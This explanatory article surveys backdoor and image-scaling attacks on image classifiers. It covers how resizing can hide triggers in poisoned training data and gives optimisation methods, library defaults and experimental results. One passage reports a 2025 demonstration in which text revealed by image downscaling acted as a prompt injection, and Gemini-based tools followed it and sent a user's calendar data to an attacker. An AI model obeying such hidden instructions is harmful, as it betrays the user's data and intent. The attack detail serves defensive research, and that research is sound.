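# Backdoor attacks that depend on preprocessing differences between training and deployment

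## What is a backdoor, and how does preprocessing differ between training and deployment?

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. A backdoored image classifier works normally on ordinary pictures, but gives an answer chosen by the attacker whenever a picture contains a particular pattern or property, called the trigger. Attackers usually plant backdoors through data poisoning, in which they alter or add training examples that the developer then unknowingly uses to train the model. Research on backdoor attacks against deep neural networks began to grow rapidly in 2017.

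Before a model receives a picture, software decodes the file, converts its colours, shrinks it, crops it and rescales its numbers. Engineers call these steps preprocessing. The result, often a square of only 224 by 224 pixels, can differ from what a person sees when they open the file. Developers often write the steps twice, once in the training code and once in the product, and the two versions can differ. An attacker can use preprocessing to hide a trigger from anyone who checks the training data. A separate attack, with its own requirements, uses the difference between the two versions to control when the backdoor works.

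### A patch in the corner

Suppose a company trains a road-sign classifier on 50,000 images in ten classes. An attacker takes 1,500 pictures of other signs, pastes a small yellow square into the bottom right corner of each, labels them all "speed limit" and gets them into the training set. The model is trained to fit every example, and the square is the easiest shared feature of the altered pictures to learn, so the model learns to connect it with "speed limit". The model still recognises a plain stop sign, but it classifies a stop sign with the yellow square as "speed limit".

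"Speed limit" is the target class here, and the poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, is 1,500 out of 50,000, or 3%. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) describes one of the first real experiments of this kind, by Gu and colleagues in 2017. Gu's team put a small pixel pattern in the corner of handwritten digits and poisoned 10% of the training set. The trigger then worked more than 99% of the time, while accuracy on untouched digits fell by only 0.17%. Later attacks needed much less poisoned data. In the same overview, a face-recognition attack that used a pair of black-framed glasses as its trigger succeeded more than 90% of the time at a poisoning rate of about 0.01%.

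Two numbers describe the result of any such attack. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test inputs without a trigger, and it has to stay close to that of an unpoisoned model or the developer will notice. The attack success rate (ASR) is

ASR = (triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class) ÷ (all triggered test images from other classes).

Guo and colleagues measure ASR only on triggered images from other classes, whereas *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) defines it over all triggered test samples. Under the broader definition, a classifier without a backdoor would score about 10% on ten equally large classes, because it correctly assigns the target class's own images to that class. Excluding those images is better when success rates are low.

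The yellow-square attack is dirty-label poisoning because the attacker changed the labels, and anyone who looked through the "speed limit" folder would find stop signs. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so every label is still correct. Guo and colleagues explain that this is harder because the model can already classify those images by their ordinary features, and training does little to make it rely on the trigger. Clean-label papers often give the poisoning rate within the target class instead of the rate over the whole training set. If there are ten equal classes, poisoning 20% of one class poisons 2% of the data.

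The attacker considered here can get images into the training set and later submit images to the finished system. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, name open datasets, web scraping and third-party data vendors as the ways into the training set. The attacker has no access to the training code, the model's weights or the preprocessing software. Guo and colleagues call this "partial control", as opposed to the "full control" of an attacker who trains the model for someone else. Gao and colleagues similarly distinguish attacks on data collection from attacks through outsourced training or tampered code.

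A partial-control attacker may still know about parts of the system they don't control. They may well know which architecture the developer uses, and they need some knowledge of the resizer if their attack works through resizing. Their options also depend on how they submit the test image. An attacker who uploads a file chooses every pixel, but one who holds an object up to a camera can't use tricks that depend on exact pixel values.

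### From photograph to model input

A phone photograph sent to a typical ImageNet classifier might start as a JPEG file of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels. ImageNet is the standard collection of labelled photographs for training and testing image models.

The first step is decoding. A JPEG file stores compressed frequency coefficients for small blocks of the image. The decoder unpacks them, scales them back up and runs an inverse discrete cosine transform to recover the brightness and colour of each pixel. That transform takes most of the computing time, so some libraries use a faster version with slightly lower image quality. As a result, the same file decodes to slightly different pixel values in different libraries.

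The next step is colour conversion. Models usually take red, green and blue values, but many hardware decoders output a format that separates brightness from colour and stores the colour more coarsely. Converting that format back gives different values from a direct decode. Channel order can also differ. *ML-EXray* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021), a study of models on phones and other small devices, points out that one popular network takes red first and another takes blue first. Using the wrong order does not produce an error message.

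Resizing changes the image most. A common recipe shrinks the shorter side to 256 pixels. If that side starts at 3,000 pixels, the scaling ratio is about 11.7, which leaves one output pixel for about every 137 in the original. The simplest algorithm, nearest-neighbour, copies a single input pixel for each output pixel and discards the rest. Bilinear and bicubic resizing compute weighted averages, but the size of the window they average over depends on the library, and this makes resizing open to manipulation. *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (Shocher, 2026) shows that halving an image twice generally gives a different result from shrinking it to a quarter of its size in one step. An app that shrinks an image before upload therefore changes what the server's resizer will produce.

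The recipe then cuts the central 224 by 224 pixels out of the 256-by-341 image, which keeps about 57% of the original photograph's area. If a developer skips the crop and squeezes the whole photograph into a square, the result includes the whole scene, but everything in it is a quarter narrower. *MLModelScope* (2020), a platform for evaluating models, reports that omitting the centre crop changes top-1 accuracy (the share of images for which the model's first answer is right) by 1.45% to 7.5%.

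The last step, normalisation, rescales pixel values from the range 0 to 255 to the range used in training, such as −1 to 1. If the deployment code rescales them to 0 to 1 instead, black pixels get the value 0, which meant mid-grey in training. The model therefore receives a washed-out image but still partly works, which makes the fault hard to find.

Some differences between the two pipelines are deliberate. During training, developers usually crop a random part of each image, resize it and flip half of the images left to right, so that the model sees more variety. At test time they use the fixed centre crop. *Domain-Specific Self-Supervised Learning for Cuneiform Sign Representation* (2026) describes this arrangement. Random cropping also changes the apparent size of objects. *What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification* (2026) cites Touvron and colleagues' finding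 that a model loses accuracy when the test resolution does not suit its training, and recovers much of that accuracy after some further training at the test resolution.

Other differences arise when developers rewrite the preprocessing code for deployment. Phones and embedded chips often cannot run the Python libraries that prepared the training data. Qiu and colleagues describe how app developers therefore have to write new code that imitates the training pipeline, with no easy way to check that it matches. *EdgeSight* (2024), a design for running models on edge hardware, has its own JPEG decoder, modified from an open-source one, and its own resizing and cropping module modelled on the ImageNet training script. Small numerical differences are hard to avoid even when developers are careful.

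### What an innocent mismatch costs

Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, built a benchmark, ImageNet-S, to measure these differences one at a time. They processed the ImageNet images with three decoders (Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg) and six resizers (the nearest-neighbour, bilinear and cubic methods of both Pillow and OpenCV). They held the decoder fixed while they varied the resizer, and the other way round. Their most useful experiment trained the same network, a ResNet-50, separately with each resizer and tested every version with all six. Part of the result, in per cent top-1 accuracy:

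| Resizer in training | Test: Pillow bilinear | Pillow nearest | Pillow cubic | OpenCV nearest | OpenCV bilinear | OpenCV cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.57 | 72.17 | 76.51 | 72.09 | 75.35 | 74.07 |
| Pillow nearest | 74.87 | 75.99 | 75.55 | 75.97 | 76.00 | 76.06 |
| OpenCV bilinear | 75.84 | 75.27 | 76.45 | 75.25 | 76.68 | 76.44 |
| Random choice among the six | 76.15 | 75.88 | 76.34 | 75.79 | 76.44 | 76.33 |

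The largest drop in the first row is about 4.5 percentage points. Switching between Pillow's bilinear resizer and OpenCV's causes a drop of 1.2 points, even though both are called bilinear. The drops also depend on the direction of the switch. A model trained on smooth Pillow images does badly on nearest-neighbour images, but a model trained on nearest-neighbour images loses little on most of the others. Picking a resizer at random for each training step nearly eliminates these differences.

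The paper's two results on decoders seem to conflict. In a table of thirteen ready-made networks, Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg give almost identical accuracy. In a controlled run like the one above, a model trained on Pillow's output loses 1.1 points on FFmpeg's. This is probably because the ready-made networks did not train on Pillow images, although the paper states that they did. All thirteen score highest on images from a fourth decoder, NVIDIA's DALI, and for four of them the DALI score equals the baseline that a later benchmark gives for networks trained with DALI. If the networks did train with DALI, the table compares three decoders that none of them trained on, and the controlled run is better evidence of what happens when the decoder changes after training.

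The later benchmark, *SysNoise* (2023), reprints the resizer experiment, and its corresponding author was also the lead author of ImageNet-S, so the two are not independent confirmations. SysNoise is much broader than ImageNet-S, however. The team trained more than twenty classification networks with DALI, then tested them with four decoders, eleven resizers and a conversion to another colour format and back. They also tested differences inside the model's own arithmetic, such as lower numerical precision. The ResNet-50 started at 76.39% accuracy and lost an average of 0.98 points from a change of decoder, 0.75 from a change of resizer (1.69 at worst) and 0.09 from the colour conversion. All the differences combined lowered its accuracy by 3.95 points, but that total includes the differences in arithmetic, so it should not be attributed to preprocessing alone.

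The effect of resizing depends heavily on the size of the network. A tiny network for microcontrollers lost 4 points on average and 9.3 at worst, while Swin-Base, a large transformer network, lost 0.21 on average. But Swin-Base was more sensitive to colour conversion than the ResNet-50, so an architecture that is robust to one preprocessing change may not be robust to another. Standard data augmentation, which helps against blur and bad weather, did not help against a change of resizer.

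More recent measurements come from narrower tasks, and some of the effects are far larger. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) ran the same trained models on the same ultrasound images with two kinds of resizing. The average error was 49.45 mm when the images were squeezed into a square and 16.59 mm with letterboxing, which keeps the proportions and pads the edges. Squeezing flattened the heads, and the models under-measured every one.

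Some large performance drops linked to preprocessing don't measure the effect of a mismatch between training and deployment. In the cuneiform study, one network fell from 58.72% to 33.99% when the preprocessing switched to cropping and flipping, but the switch changed training and testing together. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) reports a detector that dropped from 0.911 to 0.528, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, purely because of preprocessing. Those detectors have no training stage of their own, so the drop can't come from a mismatch with training. It shows only that models can be very sensitive to preprocessing.

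An accidental preprocessing mismatch typically lowers a large ImageNet classifier's accuracy by one or two percentage points. That small drop may offer developers little reassurance, because images the classifier newly gets wrong are offset by images it newly gets right. Accuracy is also averaged over images that nobody designed to exploit the mismatch.

### Three views of the same file

Three views of an image file matter for a backdoor. The inspector's view is what a person sees when opening the file at full size. The training view is what the model receives after training preprocessing, and the deployment view is what it receives after deployment preprocessing. In practice, few files are seen in all three views, because poisoned images go to the trainer and triggered test images go to the deployed model. But anyone can run a file through both pipelines and compare the results.

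In a concealment attack, the attacker prepares a large picture that looks harmless at full size and shows the trigger only after the training code shrinks it. A person who checks the dataset sees nothing odd, but the model still learns the backdoor. The attack depends on the difference between the picture the person inspects and the one used for training, so training and deployment can use exactly the same software.

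A mismatch-activated backdoor depends on the difference between the training view and the deployment view. The triggered input activates the backdoor under deployment preprocessing but not under training preprocessing. A developer who tests the model inside the training pipeline would therefore find nothing wrong, even on the triggered input.

The literature does not always distinguish concealment attacks from mismatch-activated backdoors. Guo and colleagues list the hidden-by-resizing attack under "exploitation of input-preprocessing", a heading that would fit either kind. A simple way to tell them apart is to make the training and deployment pipelines identical, because only a concealment attack can still work then.

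Ordinary backdoors, like the yellow square, are designed without preprocessing in mind. Any mismatch is accidental, and it may have no effect or may ruin the attack. For example, the training code might shrink each square picture straight to 224 by 224 pixels, corner patch included, while the product shrinks it to 256 by 256 and keeps the central 224 by 224. The crop removes 16 pixels from every edge, so a ten-pixel patch in the corner is gone before the image reaches the model. The ASR drops to almost nothing, even though the backdoor is still in the weights and would respond to the same patch nearer the centre.

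## How can resizing change what an image shows?

Shrinking an image can change what it shows because many resizing functions compute the small image from only a fraction of the large one's pixels. Concealment attacks require this effect. An attacker who knows which pixels the function uses can change those and leave the rest alone.

### How a resizer chooses its pixels

The textbook chapter *Resampling* describes a digital image as a grid of samples, each of which measures the scene at one point. Shrinking the image replaces this grid with a coarser one. For every pixel of the small image, the software finds the matching position in the large image, places a window called the kernel around it, and adds up the pixels in the window, each multiplied by a weight. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, write the calculation for a single row of pixels as

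d(p) = Σ w(p·β − u) · s(u)

where s(u) is the input pixel at position u, d(p) is output pixel number p, w is the weight function and β is the scaling ratio. The sum runs over the whole row, but w is zero outside the kernel. Common libraries shrink an image horizontally first and then vertically, using the same calculation both times.

The kernel moves β pixels along the row for each new output pixel. If it is narrower than β pixels, it skips some pixels in the row, and their colours don't affect the result.

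Resizing algorithms differ mainly in their kernels. The nearest-neighbour kernel covers one pixel. The basic bilinear kernel is two pixels wide, with weights that fall linearly from the centre. The basic bicubic kernel is four pixels wide and gives its outer pixels slightly negative weights. Area scaling computes each output pixel as the plain average of the pixels in a kernel as wide as the scaling ratio.

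When software shrinks an image from 896 by 896 pixels to 224 by 224, each output pixel corresponds to a 4 by 4 block of input pixels. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one pixel from each block, so it uses 1/16 of the image. Basic bilinear resizing uses up to 2 by 2 pixels per block, or about 1/4 of the image. Some libraries align the input and output grids so that each sampling point falls exactly on an input pixel. The neighbouring pixels then get zero weight, and bilinear resizing also copies only one pixel per block. Area scaling uses all sixteen pixels in each block, as does bilinear resizing with a kernel that widens with the scaling ratio. In this example, that kernel would be eight pixels wide and would overlap the kernels next to it.

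For a square picture and a kernel of width σ, resizing reads at most a fraction (σ/β)² of the pixels. The table gives this limit for several scaling ratios. The last column is for a phone photograph whose 3,000-pixel side is shrunk to 256 pixels.

| Kernel | Ratio 2 | Ratio 4 | Ratio 8 | Ratio 11.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour (width 1) | 25% | 6.25% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Bilinear, fixed width 2 | 100% | 25% | 6.25% | 2.9% |
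| Bicubic, fixed width 4 | 100% | 100% | 25% | 11.7% |
| Area, or a kernel widened with the ratio | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

### Aliasing, by accident and on purpose

Skipping pixels does little harm to a smooth picture, where neighbouring pixels are nearly the same, but it can distort fine patterns. According to the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, samples capture a pattern reliably only if the sampling rate is at least twice the pattern's highest frequency. At ratio 4, the small image can therefore hold only patterns that repeat every eight or more original pixels. Skipping pixels turns a finer pattern into a different, coarser one, an effect called aliasing. Anti-aliasing prevents this by smoothing fine patterns away during resizing, usually with a wider kernel.

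An attacker can use aliasing to make a picture change when it is resized. For example, the attacker could take a plain white picture of 896 by 896 pixels and, in every 4-by-4 block, blacken the one pixel that nearest-neighbour resizing to 224 by 224 copies. On a screen, the full-size picture would still give off 15/16 of its light and look almost white, but the resized picture would be completely black. Area scaling would instead produce a very light grey, close to what a person sees in the full-size picture.

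The attacker can make the small image show any picture by choosing the colour of each of those pixels. Quiring and colleagues call this "targeted aliasing".

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Placing pixels by hand works for nearest-neighbour, but it becomes impractical when each output pixel mixes several input pixels. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, automated the process. Let S be the cover image, T the small hidden image and Δ the change that the attacker makes to S. Their method solves this problem:

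minimise ‖Δ‖²

subject to |scale(S + Δ) − T| ≤ ε · 255 at every output pixel, and 0 ≤ S + Δ ≤ 255 at every input pixel.

The first line minimizes the total squared change to the cover image. The first condition requires the downscaled result to match the hidden image within a tolerance ε. Xiao and colleagues set ε to 0.01, which allows an error of about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255. The second condition keeps every pixel within the range an ordinary image file can store.

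To solve the problem, the attacker needs the resizer's weights. Resizing multiplies three matrices, L · X · R, where X is the image and L and R hold the vertical and horizontal weights. The attacker can read the weights from the source code or measure them. Xiao and colleagues measured them by resizing a black image with a white diagonal line, which shows how much each input position contributes to each output position. For example, when Pillow's bilinear resizer halves a row of four pixels, the first output pixel is the sum of 3/7 of the first input pixel, 3/7 of the second and 1/7 of the third.

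The method then works backwards through the resizing steps. It first finds a tall, narrow image that shrinks vertically to the hidden image, then a full-size image that shrinks horizontally to the narrow one. Each column or row is a separate small problem that a standard quadratic-programming solver can handle.

Many different large images shrink to the same small one, so the attacker usually has many to choose from. In the 896-to-224 example, the attacker can set 802,816 pixel values in each colour channel and has to match only 50,176 output values. That freedom alone doesn't make the change hard to see. Area scaling also maps many large images to the same small one, yet it resists the attack well.

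How much an attacker must change the original image depends on how strongly the resizing weights concentrate on a few pixels. If the kernels do not overlap and no pixel hits the limits of its range, the smallest total squared change that shifts one output pixel by δ brightness levels is δ² divided by the sum of the squared weights. To darken an output pixel by 160 levels at ratio 4, the attacker has to darken its 4-by-4 block by an average of 10 levels under nearest-neighbour, 40 levels under bilinear with four equal weights, and the full 160 levels under area scaling. From a normal viewing distance, a person sees roughly the average of each block, so the attacker can hide a dark shape if the software uses nearest-neighbour, but not if it uses area scaling.

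Xiao and colleagues tested the attack on image classifiers built with three frameworks: Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch. The cover image was a sheep-like picture of 672 by 224 pixels, and the hidden image was a wolf-like picture of 224 by 224. The attack worked against nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing in all three frameworks. That was a demanding test in one respect, because the picture shrank in only one direction, and only by a factor of three. The team did not establish whether area or Lanczos resizing was vulnerable. (Lanczos is a high-quality method with a wider kernel.)

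They also attacked four commercial image-recognition services, run by Microsoft, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent. They didn't know how the services resized images, so they first had to discover each one's settings. They considered 600 combinations of 100 possible input sizes and six resizers, and tested four at a time with probe images. Each probe hid four animals, each of which appeared only under one combination, so the service's answer revealed its settings. The full search took 150 images and a few minutes. They then hid a sheep in each of 935 photographs of other things. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent ranked "sheep" or "goat" first for all of them, while Microsoft's results were less clear-cut.

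These experiments prove that an attacker can control what the model receives, but they are weaker evidence that people would not notice the change. The method minimizes the visible change, but an attack counted as a success if the resized image matched the hidden image and the classifier gave the wrong answer, even if the change was easy to see.

### Kernel width and scaling ratio

Quiring and colleagues traced the vulnerability in all the affected resizers to the combination of scaling ratio and kernel width. The attacker controls the ratio because they can submit a larger image. If the kernel width is fixed, doubling the image's side lengths cuts the share of pixels read to a quarter. The library sets the kernel width, which the attacker usually cannot change.

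The team read the source code of OpenCV 4.1, Pillow 6.0 and TensorFlow 1.14. OpenCV and TensorFlow used fixed kernel widths of one pixel for nearest-neighbour, two for bilinear and four for bicubic, whatever the scaling ratio. Pillow widened its kernels in proportion to the ratio for every method except nearest-neighbour. In the libraries that offered area scaling, its kernel was as wide as the ratio.

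Default settings mattered most because many developers never change them. Caffe, which relied on OpenCV, and TensorFlow both defaulted to bilinear scaling with a fixed-width kernel, which is vulnerable. PyTorch also defaulted to bilinear scaling but used Pillow's wider kernel. Developers who called Pillow directly got nearest-neighbour scaling by default, which is the most vulnerable method.

To test the analysis, Quiring and colleagues built attack images from 600 ImageNet photographs with scaling ratios between 2 and 10. They checked whether a standard classifier, VGG19, recognised the hidden image after resizing. It nearly always did, even with Pillow, whose bilinear method had the lowest success rate at 87%. They then asked 36 people what they saw in the full-size attack images. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, participants missed most attacks once the ratio exceeded 5. With Pillow's bilinear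 and bicubic methods, they spotted the hidden image every time.

This second test probably explains why the two papers seem to disagree about Pillow. Xiao and colleagues list Pillow among the libraries that TensorFlow programs use and mark bilinear and bicubic resizing as vulnerable for TensorFlow, but they don't give separate results for each library. An attacker can make Pillow produce the hidden image, but only if that image is also visible at full size. A Pillow-style bilinear kernel gives every input pixel the same total influence on the output, except near the edges. The average brightness of any sizeable patch therefore stays about the same after resizing, so the attacker can't darken the patch in the small image without darkening it in the large one.

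Someone who skims thousands of training images would probably miss the attack more often than the participants in the user study did. The participants knew that a picture might show more than one thing, and they had only a few pictures to judge.

The share of pixels a resizer reads is a useful warning sign but a poor measure of safety, because the resizer may weight those pixels very unequally. Quiring and colleagues illustrate their argument with a kernel four pixels wide, which defeats the attack at ratio 4 because it covers every pixel. A fixed-width bicubic kernel also covers every pixel at that ratio, but it offers much less protection than their example suggests. When the sampling point falls midway between two pixels, the standard bicubic weights along each axis are −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16, so the four pixels in the middle of each block have nearly all the influence. By the same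 arithmetic as before, darkening an output pixel by 160 levels takes an average change of only about 24 levels across the block, less than the 40 that bilinear requires. Quiring and colleagues themselves say that an ideal resizer would read all the pixels and weight them equally. This requires more computation and sometimes makes the image blurrier.

### What the libraries do now

Some of these defaults have changed since 2020, and Pillow no longer uses nearest-neighbour by default for ordinary pictures. The tutorial *Image resize* gives bicubic as the default filter. According to Pillow's documentation, its bilinear and bicubic methods use all the pixels that may contribute to the output. The switch to this anti-aliased resizing was an older change, which the release notes date to version 2.7.0. But Pillow always uses nearest-neighbour to resize images that store their colours in a limited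 palette, as GIF files and some PNG files do. Converting such a file to full colour before resizing avoids the problem.

Torchvision, PyTorch's image library, currently resizes images using bilinear interpolation with anti-aliasing by default, according to PyTorch's *Resize* documentation. Before version 0.17, the same line of code would by default apply anti-aliasing to a Pillow image but not to a tensor, the array format that PyTorch models take as input. A developer who trained on Pillow images and deployed with tensors could therefore create a preprocessing mismatch without changing any settings.

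The other two libraries have changed less. OpenCV's resizing guide still shows bilinear as the default method, and the function it describes has no anti-aliasing option, though developers can select area scaling instead. The *tf.image.resize* page for TensorFlow 2.1 lists bilinear resizing with anti-aliasing off by default. According to TensorFlow's documentation, turning it on widens the kernel when an image shrinks. Keras 3, a neural network library, also leaves anti-aliasing off by default, according to R Documentation's *op_image_resize* page.

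A developer who accepts the defaults can therefore still get a vulnerable resizer. Two developers who both choose "bilinear" can also get very different kernels, which is consistent with the accuracy drop that Wang and colleagues measured between Pillow's bilinear method and OpenCV's.

### Attacks on recent systems

Recent demonstrations target vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input. The attacks take place at inference, when someone uses a finished model, and don't involve poisoning the training data. They use a technique known as prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a picture and the model may follow them as if the user had written them.

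*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, showed that the attack worked on several commercial products, including Gemini's command-line tool, Gemini's web interface and Google Assistant. When the user uploaded an innocent-looking picture, the system shrank it, and readable instructions appeared in the version the model received. In one case, the model followed them and sent the user's calendar data to an attacker. This also required a configuration that let the model use outside tools without asking for confirmation.

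Trail of Bits first identified each product's resizing method using test images such as checkerboards and concentric circles. Their bicubic attack uses a picture with large dark areas. It brightens the heavily weighted pixels in those areas so that the background turns red after resizing, while the letters stay black. The company found this approach most effective against bicubic resizing, as expected, since the bicubic kernel concentrates its weight on a few pixels. The demonstration shows that products in 2025 still resized images in an exploitable way, but it doesn't show how the companies behind them prepared their training data.

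Resizing can also reveal hidden text that does not depend on skipped pixels. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to blend words into busy textures such as leaves and woven cloth. Several commercial models failed to report the words at 512 by 512 pixels but often read them after the image was shrunk to 64 by 64. The effect was much weaker at 128 pixels and nearly gone at 224, the input size of many image classifiers.

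Area scaling and smoothing barely reduced the success rate of these attacks, probably because the words are already present in the full-size image's broad pattern of light and dark, and the texture distracts from them. Shrinking removes the texture but keeps the pattern, so a resizer that averages faithfully will preserve the message. The team measured what models reported but didn't test what people noticed, and a person might well have seen the words in the original.

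Resizing can also make details disappear. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) constructed pairs of visibly different pictures that become bit-for-bit identical after a vision-language model's resizer processes them. One picture might contain three marks and the other two, so the correct answer to a counting question differs, but the model cannot tell them apart. The researchers built the pairs to test models, and the pairs are not an attack in themselves.

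Area scaling averages the pixels in each block, so making one pixel 20 levels brighter and another in the same block 20 levels darker leaves the resized image unchanged. For anti-aliased bicubic resizing at ratio 2, the pattern 1, −3, 3, −1 cancelled out exactly when it was multiplied to make it visible and added to four neighbouring columns. Exact cancellation is possible because image libraries often store their resizing weights as whole numbers. A resizing method can therefore read every pixel and still remove visible details before the image reaches the model.

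But the cancelling pattern has to keep pixel values between 0 and 255, and often it can't. For Lanczos resizing at ratio 2, it would need a change of at least 63,150 levels. Among the 20 bicubic configurations that Cakiroglu and colleagues examined, the construction worked for all 17 with whole-number ratios and for none of the other three. Ordinary photographs are rarely exactly the right size, and even among those the team resized to fit, only a small minority could carry a clearly legible mark.

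## How does poisoned data hidden by resizing plant a backdoor?

A model learns a trigger hidden by resizing just as it learns the yellow square on the road signs, because the trigger is clearly visible in the shrunken pictures it trains on.

### From a harmless-looking file to a backdoor

Suppose a developer stores training pictures at 256 by 256 pixels and trains a model that takes 32 by 32 pixel inputs. The training code shrinks each side by a factor of 8 using nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies one pixel in every 64. An attacker wants the model to respond to a 4 by 4 pixel black square in the lower left corner of the shrunken picture.

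The attacker shrinks a copy of an ordinary picture with the developer's resizing method and paints the square onto the small copy. This small copy is the hidden image, and the untouched full-size picture is the cover image. The attacker then solves the optimisation problem from the previous section, which in this simple case means blackening the 16 pixels in the cover image that the resizer will copy for the square. These are scattered over a corner region of 1,024 pixels, so the corner looks faintly speckled at most.

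The attacker gives the file the target label and gets it into the training set. During training, the code shrinks the picture before passing it to the model, and the 16 specks close up into a solid black square. After enough of these examples, the model learns to associate the square with the target class. Once the model is in use, any picture with an ordinary, visible black square in that corner can activate the backdoor. Gao and colleagues point out that the attacker doesn't need an image-scaling attack at that stage.

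Anyone who inspected the shrunken images would see the square, but few people do. Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, observe that developers usually combine resizing and training in one pipeline, and that annotation companies find it more practical to check the raw files than the intermediate results. These companies may not even know which input size their clients will choose.

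### A hidden trigger does not hide a wrong label

This attack is still dirty-label poisoning. If the cover image shows a horse and the target class is "ship", an inspector will find a horse labelled as a ship, even though they won't notice the black square.

The attacker can avoid this by using a cover image that belongs to the target class. *Decamouflage* (Kim, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from face recognition. The attacker adds black-framed glasses to pictures of Alice and Bob, then disguises each one as a picture of the system's administrator. An inspector sees the administrator's face, correctly labelled. After resizing, the model is trained on Alice or Bob in glasses under that same label, so it learns to associate the glasses with the administrator.

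The inspector therefore sees clean-label data, while the model trains on dirty-label data. This avoids the usual weakness of clean-label poisoning, because the shrunken pictures don't contain the administrator's features and the glasses are the best remaining clue to the label. But the attacker has to hide a completely different picture instead of a small patch, which requires altering pixels across the whole image.

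### Quiring and Rieck's backdoor experiment

Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, were the first to analyse data poisoning combined with image-scaling attacks. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 40,000 images for training and 10,000 for validation. They chose a small network that other researchers often use to study attacks. It takes inputs of 32 by 32 pixels, the original size of CIFAR-10 images, so they first enlarged the images to 256 by 256 with OpenCV's Lanczos method to make downscaling necessary. They chose the ratio to resemble those that occur when ImageNet photographs are shrunk for common classifiers.

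Their trigger was a filled black square in the lower left corner. They added it to a varying number of training images and relabeled those images as the target class. They used each of the ten classes as the target in turn and averaged the results, excluding images of the target class from the attack success rate. As a baseline, they ran the same attack without hiding the square.

Guo and colleagues report an attack success rate above 90% with 5% of the training data poisoned, or about 2,000 images. Accuracy on untouched test images barely changed, and hiding the square with an image-scaling attack did not lower the success rate.

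The way the attack works nearly guarantees that last result. Quiring and Rieck required the shrunken attack image to match the hidden image to within one brightness level out of 255 at every pixel, so the model receives practically the same numbers whether or not the square was visible in the file. The experiment confirms that the optimisation can meet this requirement and that the remaining errors don't disturb the backdoor.

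The resizing conditions also favoured the attacker. Quiring and Rieck used bilinear resizing in TensorFlow 1.13 and left out other algorithms because these would work identically at their chosen ratio. This is probably because, at a ratio of exactly 8, bilinear resizing in that version of TensorFlow copies a single pixel from each block, as nearest-neighbour does. The result therefore doesn't carry over to resizers that average many pixels.

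Quiring and Rieck report that the hidden square also left visible, unusual noise in that corner, because the altered pixels contrast strongly with their neighbours. They judged that someone checking the images quickly would have trouble noticing it, but they didn't test this on people.

The labels would have been a bigger problem for a real attacker. Each class had about 4,000 training images, so adding roughly 2,000 pictures from other classes to the target class would leave about a third of it visibly mislabelled. Even at a poisoning rate of 1%, about 9% would be mislabelled. Anyone who compared the pictures with their labels would notice this without seeing a trigger. Quiring and Rieck concede that their simple square trigger, which they did not try to optimise, needs a relatively large amount of poisoned data.

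### Hiding the trigger in test images or in training images

Quiring and Rieck ran the attack in two versions, which address different risks to the attacker.

In one version, the training images contain visible black squares, and the attacker hides the square only in the pictures submitted to the finished model. This suits an attacker who trains the model for a customer who never sees the training data but might examine the pictures that the model gets wrong. This version doesn't help an attacker who can only contribute data, because the squares are visible in the training set.

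In the other version, the attacker also hides the square in the training images. Quiring and Rieck have in mind an insider who can alter a company's data but not its training process. They report that the two versions had the same ASR and left the square equally visible.

Their wording suggests that the second version hid the square in both training and test images. If so, it did not directly test a use they consider especially relevant, in which the attacker hides the trigger during training and later shows it openly, for example as a sticker on a road sign. The omission hardly matters for a digital square, because a hidden square and a visible one are almost the same after shrinking. It matters more for a sticker photographed from an angle in poor light, which can differ more from the hidden trigger.

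All these runs used the same resizing method and output size for training and test images, so they demonstrate a concealment attack rather than a backdoor activated by a preprocessing mismatch. If anything, the attacker benefits when training and deployment preprocessing match. The attacker needs to know how the training code resizes images and, if the test images also hide the trigger, how the deployed system resizes them.

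### Further tests in 2023

Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) mainly studied detectors in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*. In an appendix, they report two further experiments that they ran to check that the backdoors in their detection tests worked.

The first experiment again used 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, the same network design and a black box as the trigger. Poisoning 1% of the training images gave an ASR of 68%, and poisoning 10% gave 97%, with little effect on clean accuracy. The team then hid the box in the test images, which changed the ASR by less than 1%. This figure supports the earlier finding, although two of the three researchers also ran the earlier study. It applies only to triggers hidden in test images and does not measure how well a model learns from training images with a hidden trigger.

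The second experiment did train on hidden triggers, and it used real photographs. The team took 585 ImageNet pictures and hid a black box of 225 pixels in each one, which covered about 0.4% of the picture after shrinking to 224 by 224. They then fine-tuned VGG19, meaning they continued training the finished network on a small new dataset. This dataset contained 350 of the pictures with a hidden box, all labelled with a randomly chosen target class, and 2,000 unaltered pictures. The team used the remaining 235 pictures with a hidden box to test the attack.

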